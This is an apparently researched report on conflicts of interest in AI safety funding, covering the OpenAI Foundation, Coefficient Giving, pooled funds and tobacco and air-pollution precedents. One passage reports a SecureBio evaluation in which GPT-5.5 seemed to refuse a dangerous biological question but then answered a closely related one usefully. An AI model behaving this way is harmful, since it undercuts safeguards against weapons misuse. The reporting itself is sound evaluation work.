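One evaluator's report would rarely move a company's share price by 20%. For a company worth $500 billion, a fall that large would require investors to decide that its future profits were worth $100 billion less. Most reports deal with a few models, which the company can patch or replace within months, and investors already expect AI models to have flaws. A company that has not listed its shares on a stock exchange also has no daily price for a report to move.

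OpenAI had bad safety news in 2026, including the July incident at Hugging Face. But its valuation kept rising, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It might have risen more without the incident, but investors evidently cared more about other things.

Donors have much more at stake in a whole line of research, such as work on whether to slow AI development, than in a single report, because years of such work could change the law for every company. A donor who wanted to protect their wealth would have little reason to interfere with one report and more reason to avoid funding certain subjects.

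Nonprofits with different donors may also see their incomes rise and fall together if those donors hold AI stock. Suppose a group has a $10 million budget, $6 million of which comes from several people with AI shares. If those shares lose half their value and the donors cut their gifts in proportion, the group loses $3 million. It can look for new donors, but other safety groups will be looking too. The need for safety research might shrink if the shares fell because AI had proved disappointing, but it would grow if they fell after a serious accident.

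### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the largest donor of this kind, also controls the company whose shares it owns. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (January 2026) put the Foundation's assets at roughly $130 billion, mostly a 26% stake in OpenAI's business. EconoTimes reported that a later tax filing listed about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025, for a total of about $167 billion. The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million on hand.

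American law requires most large private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation has no such minimum because it is legally a public charity. Paying out 5% of its $167 billion in assets would mean giving over $8 billion a year. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, or about 0.025% of its assets.

The Foundation spends so little of its wealth that a lower share price would not force the grant cuts described in the example above. It has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and life sciences, and after a 20% fall its stake would still be worth more than five times that. But it holds shares and needs cash to make grants, so it may have more trouble raising money when investors are nervous.

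The OpenAI Foundation has not said when it will spend the $25 billion it has committed. In March 2026 its board chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. At that rate, spending the $25 billion would take up to 25 years.

#### Control and the two boards

In January 2026, the Foundation and the company had the same directors with one exception, and Taylor chairs both boards. In September, the Foundation appointed to its board Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI.

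This structure gives the Foundation a power that ordinary donors lack. If a grantee concludes that OpenAI should delay a model by six months, the committee can take up the warning immediately. But the delay would reduce the value of the Foundation's main asset, and most of its directors are also accountable for the company's results.

Taylor has defended the arrangement by arguing that OpenAI's success will leave the nonprofit with more to give. That is true, but it also creates the conflict of interest, because the Foundation's charitable work becomes a reason to want the company to grow.

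Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two organisations were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She preferred how California handled nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The state had their charitable wealth placed in new foundations with separate boards, such as the California Endowment.

OpenAI's defenders can cite the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls a drug company and uses income from its stake to fund a great deal of science. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has an independent board and gives large, predictable sums each year. The comparison doesn't settle how an AI foundation should behave. A foundation that gave up control of OpenAI would have less of a conflict of interest as a donor, but it could no longer stop the company from doing something dangerous.

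#### Who has received the money

The Foundation announced at least $130 million in resilience grants in June 2026. Its best-documented safety grant since then is $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. One of SecureBio's two divisions, Detection, looks for new diseases by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, without deciding in advance which germs to look for. The other, AI, tests whether models from OpenAI and other companies could help someone make a biological weapon.

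The grant pays only for detection. SecureBio's *building a three day early warning* describes a plan to cut the time from taking a sample to a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to extend the nasal swab programme to three more cities. The grant's terms do not limit what any part of SecureBio may research, publish or say. The AI team has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables.

These are good terms, but a restricted grant can still help the rest of an organisation. Suppose a nonprofit had planned to spend $2 million of its own reserves on detection. Once a donor pays for that work, the nonprofit can spend the $2 million on testing models. Its leaders also know that losing the donor would hurt their colleagues, even if the testing team receives none of the donor's money.

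SecureBio's behaviour is reassuring so far. In April 2026, while the grant was still pending, its AI team published a critical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On several tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then answered a closely related one in a way the user could easily apply. OpenAI had paid for that evaluation, which is a more direct tie than the Foundation's grant to the other division. We can't tell from one critical report whether later ones will be softer, and the people at SecureBio may not notice if they are.

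Other recipients are harder to identify. On 1 October, the latest news about resilience on the OpenAI Foundation's website was still Zaremba's June essay. The Foundation has been more open about medicine. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants and described some of the projects, including OpenADMET, which will create open data on how the body absorbs drugs.

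Part of the reason may be that the model safety programme was still very new. In a summer job listing, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the OpenAI Foundation sought a "founding grantmaker" to build the programme's portfolio. Most of the senior staff Taylor announced in March came from OpenAI, including co-founder Zaremba. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the science programme, came from Coefficient Giving.

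The nonprofit also supported safety research before it became so rich, but on a much smaller scale. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page on a grant-listing site, lists one grant to the Center for AI Safety in each of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI gave only $7.5 million in total in 2024. Late in 2025, it offered another $2 million for research on harms from AI. Some critics called the offer "grantwashing" because they feared that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest and leave the largest risks unstudied.

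### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises donors and makes grants with their money. It does not own or control an AI company. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz's fortune comes mainly from Facebook, so a fall in Anthropic's value would hurt Coefficient much less than a fall in OpenAI's value would hurt the OpenAI Foundation.

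Open Philanthropy has close personal ties to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, points out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The essay reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced any grant. But a grantmaker could favour a former colleague's employer without being asked, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

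Coefficient has given $36 million to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist took part in the August inquiry at OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. That is a fair warning about money that may arrive later, but it fits this grant less well because the main fortune behind Coefficient came from social media.

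Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and an investor in Anthropic could gain from bad news about OpenAI, its main rival. If that interest had influenced the inquiry, the investigators would probably have been too harsh. They instead called the inquiry an excellent precedent. Donors' shares can bias research for or against an AI company, so a reader needs to know which company a donor has invested in.

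Redwood's accounts show how uneven such support can be. Its revenue was $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The drop may reflect accounting, since nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year it is promised. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. At its 2024 rate of spending, the remaining assets would last a little over two years. The $36 million would cover twelve more, though Redwood will presumably use it to grow.

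Having only one large donor to apply to can matter more to a small group than where that donor's money came from. Coefficient turned down a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, which builds tools for safety researchers. Coordinal's founder later said the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The rejection may have biased the founder, but the description fits Coefficient's share of the field's funding.

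### Giving after the share listings

Much more money could come from people who became rich at AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. He compares that to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. The funders on Manifund's list gave about $566 million in 2025, so 1.4% of the new money would match their giving.

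Berger's figure is a projection. At a payout of 5% a year, donors would need $800 billion in assets to give away $40 billion. The OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates at $37.8 billion. Together these come to about $205 billion, and 5% of that is roughly $10 billion a year. The rest would have to come from employees, investors and higher share prices, or from donors who spend faster than 5%. Several of these are plausible, since many donors want to spend while AI is still developing.

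The stock market listings also have to happen. Anthropic filed its first documents confidentially in June 2026, but on 21 October *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) still described its listing as planned. After a listing, employees and early investors usually have to wait some months before they can sell their shares.

#### What the founders promised

The co-founders made their pledge in January 2026 and named no recipients. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented it as a response to a concentration of wealth that could "break society", so safety research is only one of many causes it might support. The estimate of $37.8 billion is based on press reports of the founders' holdings and implies that they together own about $47 billion.

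Unlike most of the donors in this section, Anthropic's founders also run the company. Until they hand over their shares, they can choose when and to whom to give while also deciding how Anthropic treats outside researchers.

Pledging to give away stock reduces founders' personal interest in the share price, but not their charitable interest in it. Suppose a founder has $5 billion of stock and plans to give away 80%. A 20% fall in the share price would wipe out $1 billion, of which $200 million would have gone to the founder's family and $800 million to charity. A founder who believes the charities would save many lives with that money has an unselfish reason to keep the price high. This motive may be harder to resist than greed because it doesn't feel like a conflict of interest.

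#### Employees

Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and Amodei said in January that the company would match their gifts. The match is company money, even though an employee chooses who gets it. If an engineer gives a nonprofit $100,000 of shares and Anthropic adds the same amount, half of the nonprofit's $200,000 comes from a company it may later have to criticise.

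Employees' gifts have already reached groups that evaluate Anthropic's models, including SecureBio. METR, by contrast, refuses gifts from people who work at AI companies.

A thousand employees who give separately are in one way a better source of money than a single foundation, because a nonprofit that annoys some of them can still appeal to others, including those who think their employer is moving too fast. But the employees own the same stock, hear many of the same arguments at work, and may well ask the same advisers where to give, so their choices could be much more alike than those of a thousand unconnected donors.

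Anthropic could reduce this conflict of interest by paying its safety staff entirely in cash. Those employees could then recommend a delay without losing money on shares, though they might still lose their jobs. They would also have much less to give away if the company did well, and some nonprofits that hope for donations want them to hold shares.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Safety nonprofits have relied on a single new fortune before. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with several colleagues to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund gave quickly and generously, and many groups made plans that assumed the grants would continue.

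FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, little more than a week after serious doubts about its finances became public. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse removed about $32 million a year from AI safety and left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

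Even groups that had already received their grants could lose the money, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes reclaim gifts it made shortly before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, returned a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

A fall in AI shares would probably be less sudden than FTX's collapse. FTX's customers discovered that their deposits were missing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn revenue from their products, and their shares would probably still be worth something after a crash. However, the sums are now far larger, and a nonprofit that hires fifty people because share prices are rising would have more salaries to cut. A nonprofit can protect itself by keeping a year or two of expenses in cash and by valuing promised shares below their current price.

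The FTX case provides little evidence about whether donors influence findings, because the fund's grantees were not studying cryptocurrency exchanges and had no awkward results about FTX to suppress. By contrast, a safety nonprofit that takes money from OpenAI's or Anthropic's shareholders is studying the source of its donors' wealth.

### Whether grantees can still criticise

Shareholders' gifts could weaken criticism through industrial selection, without anyone threatening a grantee. Industrial selection happens when funders choose grantees whose work already suits them. People who have worked at an AI company for years or invested in one are likely to find research that makes models safer more sensible than a campaign to stop building them.

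The harm may also stay hidden for years. As long as the companies behave well, a nonprofit that would never condemn them will write the same reports as one that would. The difference appears only when a company does something that deserves condemnation, and by then the nonprofit may have fifty employees and no other donor.

SaferAI scores twelve AI companies on their safety practices. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. Anthropic regularly comes first in SaferAI's ratings, but SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score several times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The ranking could reflect the funder's interest or Anthropic's better practices, though the lower scores are evidence against simple favouritism. To separate these explanations, someone without such ties would have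 to score the same companies by the same 65 criteria.

The behaviour of other grantees is mildly encouraging. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to a coalition that has campaigned for more independence at the OpenAI Foundation. PICO received $450,000 from the Foundation with no limits on its advocacy beyond those that apply to all American charities, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it would stay in the coalition. The Foundation also lets recipients of its community grants use any company's AI tools, or none. But PICO doesn't test OpenAI's models, and it would survive without the grant more easily than a small evaluator might.

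OpenAI has treated some other critics more harshly. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, seeking internal messages about their funding and organising and any links to Musk. Some of their leaders saw this as intimidation. The subpoenas were part of a legal defence, not a grant decision, but a small nonprofit would probably still remember them when writing its next report.

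#### Donors who care more about safety

Some donors may want to hear bad news because they fear an AI catastrophe more than losing money. The OpenAI Foundation now has at least one director who says so publicly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

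Someone with those beliefs would readily accept the loss of $100 million a year in grants for a finding that makes a catastrophe even slightly less likely. But Christiano is only one director, and the Foundation's grantmaking staff choose the projects. Christiano also asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a good way to judge donors too. An observer could check whether groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies gain funding as quickly as the rest of the field over five years.

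#### Selling the shares

A donor can remove most of the conflict by selling stock. If the foundation in the first example sells $8 billion of its stock and buys unrelated assets, a 20% fall in the company's price reduces its annual grants by $20 million instead of $100 million. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition, to which PICO belongs, wants the OpenAI Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse.

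Diversifying these holdings is difficult in practice. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell in large amounts, and a donor who expects the price to double will think that selling early leaves less money for good causes. The OpenAI Foundation might also have to choose between diversifying and keeping its influence over the company. Even a broad fund of American shares would leave a donor with some exposure to AI, because companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft make up a large part of the market.

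Coefficient gives its shares in safety start-ups to a malaria charity, which removes the conflict of interest more completely because Coefficient no longer gains when the shares rise in value. This is much easier to do with a few investments than with an entire endowment.

#### Intermediaries

An organisation that stands between donor and researcher can also help, because the researcher doesn't have to please the donor personally and the donor can't easily punish the researcher for a single unwelcome paper. FAR.AI, for example, gives grants to academics and independent researchers nominated by experts. But the money for the programme came from one $12 million grant by Open Philanthropy, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*. A researcher with grants from both FAR.AI and Coefficient may therefore appear to have two sources of support when both depend largely on Moskovitz's fortune.

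An intermediary's independence from its donor is weakest when its funding is up for renewal, because a donor who dislikes its choices can let the funding end without objecting to any particular one.

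## Pooled funds and independent administrators

In a pooled fund, several donors share the cost, so the intermediary depends less on any one of them. Some pooled funds also have an independent administrator, which is separate from all the donors and chooses the recipients and manages the grants. Pooling can also reduce free-riding among companies if each agrees to pay because the others do. But funds with similar formal designs have behaved very differently, so the details of the process matter.

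### The steps of an independent process

In its strictest form, the process has five steps, each of which blocks one kind of influence and leaves another.

1. Donors commit a fixed sum for several years, before anyone knows what the research will find. A donor who dislikes a paper in the second year can't withdraw the third year's money. Donors still decide how large the fund is and what it is for.
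2. The administrator writes the call for proposals. No donor can then leave out a topic that might embarrass it. But the donors choose the administrator, and they may pick one that already shares their view of which topics matter.
3. Outside reviewers choose among the proposals, so a company can't select researchers whose methods flatter its products. The reviewers may have ties of their own, especially in a small field where many experts have worked for AI companies.
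4. The administrator signs the contracts and pays the grantees. A researcher who upsets a donor doesn't have to ask that donor for the next instalment, but may still need access to its models.
5. Researchers publish without asking donors for approval. Donors can't cut or delay a finding, although they can ignore it or pay someone else to dispute it.

The donors then decide whether to pay again. None of these five steps limits that decision, so an administrator is as vulnerable to losing funding at renewal as any other intermediary.

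Pooling helps with this problem only when the donors react differently. As an invented example, suppose five companies each give $2 million a year and each has a 10% chance of leaving after an unwelcome report. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), but the chance that all five leave is only 1 in 100,000. A group that got all $10 million from one such company would have a 10% chance of losing everything.

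Now suppose the report supports a legal limit on the size of new models. Such a law would hurt all five companies, so they may well react the same way, and the chance of losing all funding goes back up to 10%. A pooled fund therefore gives much more protection to a study that embarrasses one company than to a study that threatens the whole industry.

### The AI Safety Fund under Meridian

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with over $10 million. Part of the money came from the philanthropists Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt and from the Packard and McGovern foundations. Earlier that year, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems, and they presented the fund as one way to keep that promise.

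The Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit separate from the companies, became the administrator. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* that an advisory committee would support Meridian's work and include "experts from AI companies," independent experts and experienced grantmakers. Company experts can tell a committee which tests are technically feasible, but they can also argue against a project that would embarrass their employer. The Forum did not say how many seats they would have or whether they could vote.

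Meridian invited the first grantees instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Invitations save time, but they exclude anyone the administrator hasn't heard of. The fund also paid only for research on models already deployed, so grantees couldn't use the money to study a model before its release.

The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. One result was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can help someone fix problems in laboratory work on viruses. The test has 322 questions, many with photographs from real experiments. It was useful for AI companies to fund this test because a high score is evidence that their own products are dangerous.

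Meridian opened the second round to all applicants in late 2024, under much more detailed rules. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity described the fund as independent of its funders and stated that criticising those funders would not rule out a grant. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy and could read a sample grant contract before applying. They also had to explain how other researchers would check their work. Meridian favoured open publication unless it could cause harm or violate privacy. Biosecurity projects could receive up to $600,000 and last up to a year.

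These rules covered most of the five steps. But a promise to tolerate critics is hard to test, because an administrator can always find another reason to reject a critic's proposal. Outsiders would need to see the scores of the rejected proposals, or at least how many critics applied and how many were funded.

### The companies' own body takes over

On 12 May 2025, Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would wind down. It blamed a financial crisis caused by a shrinking pipeline of projects and the funding climate for American nonprofits. (The Frontier Model Forum dates the announcement to June.) Nothing suggests that the AI companies wanted Meridian to close, but the Forum then began to manage the fund itself instead of appointing another outside administrator.

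The Forum is a nonprofit, but AI companies govern it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the members work on policy or public affairs. Employees of the fund's four corporate donors, or of their subsidiaries, therefore help govern the body that awards the fund's grants.

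Applicants for the second round sent their proposals to Meridian by the end of January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum made the awards in November and announced them on 11 December. It gave over $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals, an average of about $473,000 each. The Forum described the selection only as "a rigorous review process". It did not name the reviewers, say whether company employees took part, or set out any rules on publication.

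Meridian's rules may still have covered these grants, since the applicants had applied under them. Without the signed contracts, an outsider can't tell whether the companies gained a say over the results or merely neglected to describe the safeguards.

One first-round project shows why a publication rule is important. Nemesys Insights, a research company, built a set of about 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with bacterial weapons. The Forum said in its annual report that the data and papers would be published after an information hazard review, which checks whether publication could help an attacker. Such a review is sensible for this subject, but the reviewers have much the same power as a company with a redaction right, and the Forum did not identify them.

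SecureBio and Nemesys, which had both received earlier grants from the fund, were among the second-round winners. Good work would be enough to explain this. Repeat grants also show why it matters who administers the fund, because a group that hopes for a third grant now has to impress an industry body.

The second round's list of projects gives no sign that the Forum preferred research that was gentle on companies, but Meridian had written the calls before the change. The two rounds used about $9.2 million of the $12 million the Forum now attributes to the fund. How the Forum spends the remaining $2.8 million will be better evidence of its preferences. Before administrative costs, that amount would pay for about six more grants of the same average size. The Forum has described plans only for this money, so the fund will end unless donors contribute again.

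### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, launched a larger pooled fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with over £15 million. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, British and Canadian public bodies, and several philanthropies. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to over £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund.

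The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of the applications. Winners included economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the results of training easier to predict.

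At the UK AI Security Institute, staff called research sponsors reviewed short first proposals and then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve theirs. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. The institute explained in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it kept sponsors off the panel so that they would not argue for projects they had helped to write.

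#### How much say the companies had

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one. The dates make this believable, because applications closed on 10 September 2025 and the institute aimed to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. OpenAI's money therefore could not have affected what researchers chose to propose. It paid for more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. At the average of £450,000 per project, £5.6 million would cover about 12 projects.

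Unlike a donor who commits in advance, a company that joins late can look at the research agenda, and perhaps the proposals, before deciding whether to pay. OpenAI did not say whether it had seen the proposals. It gave a good reason for wanting research it would not direct, which is that today's main methods may fail on future systems and someone should be working on alternatives.

The rules for other donors were looser. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, allowed each funder to set its own contract terms and to review and score applications by its own criteria, in addition to the panel's assessment. When applicants asked whether their publications needed approval, the institute replied that this would depend on the project and the funder, and advised them to check with the funder before releasing results.

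In principle, then, Anthropic could have scored a proposal by its own standards, paid for it and set conditions on the paper. There is no evidence that it did. To check, readers would need to know which donor paid for each project and on what terms. The flexible rules made it easier to combine money from public bodies, companies and venture investors, who want different things in return, but they also removed the fund's best protection at the third and fifth steps.

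The contracts also create some leverage over grantees. The institute normally pays them monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, so a small nonprofit must cover its costs first and can't change direction freely. Grantees own what they invent, but the Alignment Project receives a free licence to use it and may pass that licence on, which could let companies use inventions they only partly paid for.

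#### Whose experts

A team of seven advisers guides the project's direction and research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. One is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, is listed as a Carnegie Mellon professor, but when OpenAI joined the project he also sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board and chaired its Safety and Security Committee. A reader who looked only at the official list would miss this relevant tie, though it doesn't show that Kolter helped OpenAI or had any part in choosing grantees.

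The clearest overlap involves an adviser rather than a company. Yoshua Bengio advises the project and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants and will use it to develop a safer kind of AI system. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. When it announced the grant, it named Bengio as LawZero's founder but did not explain how it had handled this conflict. Few people know enough to judge alignment research, and many of them run groups that need grants.

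A government administrator also has interests. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presented progress on alignment as a way to increase trust in AI and help people adopt it. Officials with that aim will readily fund research that makes AI systems safer to use. They may be less willing to fund a study that concludes nobody should build the next system, although a government has more reason than a company to listen to such a study because it has to deal with the consequences of an accident.

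#### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the government said that a second round would open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, so the second round has produced no grants. The institute expects to run other academic grants.

The institute gives no reason. Donors may not have offered enough new money, or the institute may have lacked people to run the round, since members of its alignment team left in May to found Resolution. Whatever the cause, researchers who had planned to apply lost an opportunity, and a careful selection process could not make up for that.

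### The Health Effects Institute

Neither AI fund has existed long enough to show how it would treat a finding that cost its donors a lot of money. Two older bodies, which studied air pollution and tobacco, did face that test.

The US Environmental Protection Agency and motor manufacturers set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions affect health. Each side had distrusted the other's studies. The agency pays about half of the institute's core budget and the manufacturers pay the rest, in shares based on their American sales. Archibald Cox, the first Watergate special prosecutor, was the first chair of its board.

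The institute divides its scientific work between two committees whose members are independent of the donors. The Research Committee plans the programme, after consulting the donors and others, and selects and oversees the studies. The Review Committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, examines each study's final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes the report and commentary together, whether or not the study finds harm. It doesn't recommend regulations.

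The separation addresses a weakness in many funds. People who chose a project and oversaw it for three years want it to succeed, so they are poor judges of whether it did. The Alignment Project keeps research sponsors off its selection panel for a similar reason, but it has no equivalent of the Review Committee to judge finished work.

#### The Six Cities reanalysis

The institute's best-known test concerned a study it had not funded. In 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Fine particles, which come from engines, power stations and factories, were among the pollutants most closely linked to the deaths.

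The Environmental Protection Agency relied heavily on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the underlying data. Harvard had promised participants confidentiality, so it asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent check.

The institute appointed an expert panel to oversee the work and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first compared samples of the data with original records, such as questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the main calculations. It then tried other statistical models and added factors that the Harvard researchers had left out, to see whether the link would disappear.

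In 2000, Krewski and colleagues reported that the data were generally sound and that their own estimates nearly matched the originals. But they also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide also predicted deaths in the Cancer Society's data.

This is good evidence that industry can help pay for a body that confirms unwelcome results, but weaker evidence about findings that threaten a donor's whole business. Cars were only one source of the particles, and much of the cost of the new limits would fall on power companies and other industries. A closer parallel in AI would be a body, partly paid for by AI companies, that confirmed a study in favour of halting the training of larger models, a situation no AI fund has faced.

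### The Council for Tobacco Research

American tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in January 1954, soon after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. They did so on the advice of a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, and announced it in newspaper advertisements across the country. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

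The council had several features of an independent fund. A Scientific Advisory Board of respected outside scientists reviewed proposals, and most grantees could publish their findings. Over four decades it awarded hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of the research was excellent. Most grantees did not believe the industry's claims. K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists who had council funding in 1989, and most agreed that smoking was addictive and caused serious disease.

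Yet the council helped the industry mislead the public. Many of its grants paid for basic research on how cancer and other diseases develop, and this research rarely tested whether cigarettes caused them. The companies could point to it as proof that they were investigating and that scientists had more to learn. The council's first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, told the public for years that no one had proved smoking caused lung cancer.

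The companies could also bypass the scientific board. From the 1960s, industry lawyers helped choose "special projects", often by scientists who might later testify for the companies in court. Similarly, tobacco executives chose some of the Center for Indoor Air Research's projects themselves.

The freedom to publish was also limited. Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke for the council in the 1970s, later testified that its representatives had pressed him not to call the resulting tumours cancer and warned him that his funding was at stake. The council closed after the companies settled lawsuits with American states in 1998. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking, partly through the council.

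### Why the two records differ

The council's influence came mainly from its choice of questions and its special projects. The Health Effects Institute had to study whether emissions harmed people, and its Research Committee selected the studies. Peer review and the right to publish can't explain the difference, because the council offered both to most of its grantees.

The Health Effects Institute's donors also had different interests. Half of its core budget came from the regulator and half from the manufacturers, so favouring either side would have risked the other's half. The tobacco companies all gained from doubt about smoking, so they would have left together, like the five donors in the earlier example.

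The Clean Air Act gave car makers another reason to keep paying. It barred them from selling vehicles whose emission controls created an unreasonable risk to health, so they needed research the regulator would believe. A tobacco company that stopped funding honest research in the 1950s faced no such requirement.

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the projects | Who checks finished work | Publication |
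|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, under Meridian | AI companies and philanthropies | Meridian, with advisers who include company experts | Grantees arrange peer feedback | Open access preferred |
| AI Safety Fund, under the Forum | The same donors | The Forum, with unnamed reviewers | Not stated | No new rules stated |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies, philanthropies and investors | A panel and a board, and funders may also score | The UK AI Security Institute reviews a final report | Depends on the funder |
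| Health Effects Institute | A regulator and manufacturers, about half each | The Research Committee | A separate Review Committee | All studies, with a commentary |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Tobacco companies | A scientific board, with lawyers choosing some projects | No separate committee | Mostly free, with known pressure |

This comparison may overstate how much a fund's design matters. The tobacco companies wanted to create doubt from the beginning, so they had reason to leave themselves a way around the scientists. The manufacturers and the regulator wanted studies that both could accept, so they agreed to stricter rules. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the rules from that of the motives behind them. Still, donors' motives change when a finding threatens to cost them money, and it is then harder for them to quietly abandon a rule they accepted earlier.

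The Alignment Project is closer to the Health Effects Institute than the AI Safety Fund is, because public bodies help pay for it and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, runs it. But the UK AI Security Institute doesn't regulate AI companies and can't make them contribute. The Frontier Model Forum could copy several of the better rules without a new law. It could hand its remaining $2.8 million to another outside administrator, name the reviewers, promise publication without donor approval and appoint a second group of scientists to comment on the results. It could not require AI companies to pay again after a result they disliked, whereas the Clean Air Act in effect encouraged car makers to do so.

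## Disclosure, income limits and refusing company money

Safety nonprofits can decide what company money to accept, on what terms, and how much to disclose, though they can't decide how AI companies organise their giving. The mildest safeguard is to accept the money and disclose it. Stricter options are to limit how much may come from one company or to refuse company money altogether. A law could go further and require companies to fund the research whether or not they like the results.

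### The FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems secret so that AI companies could not train models on them. More than 60 mathematicians contributed under non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email their problems or use online editing tools.

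On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored under 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

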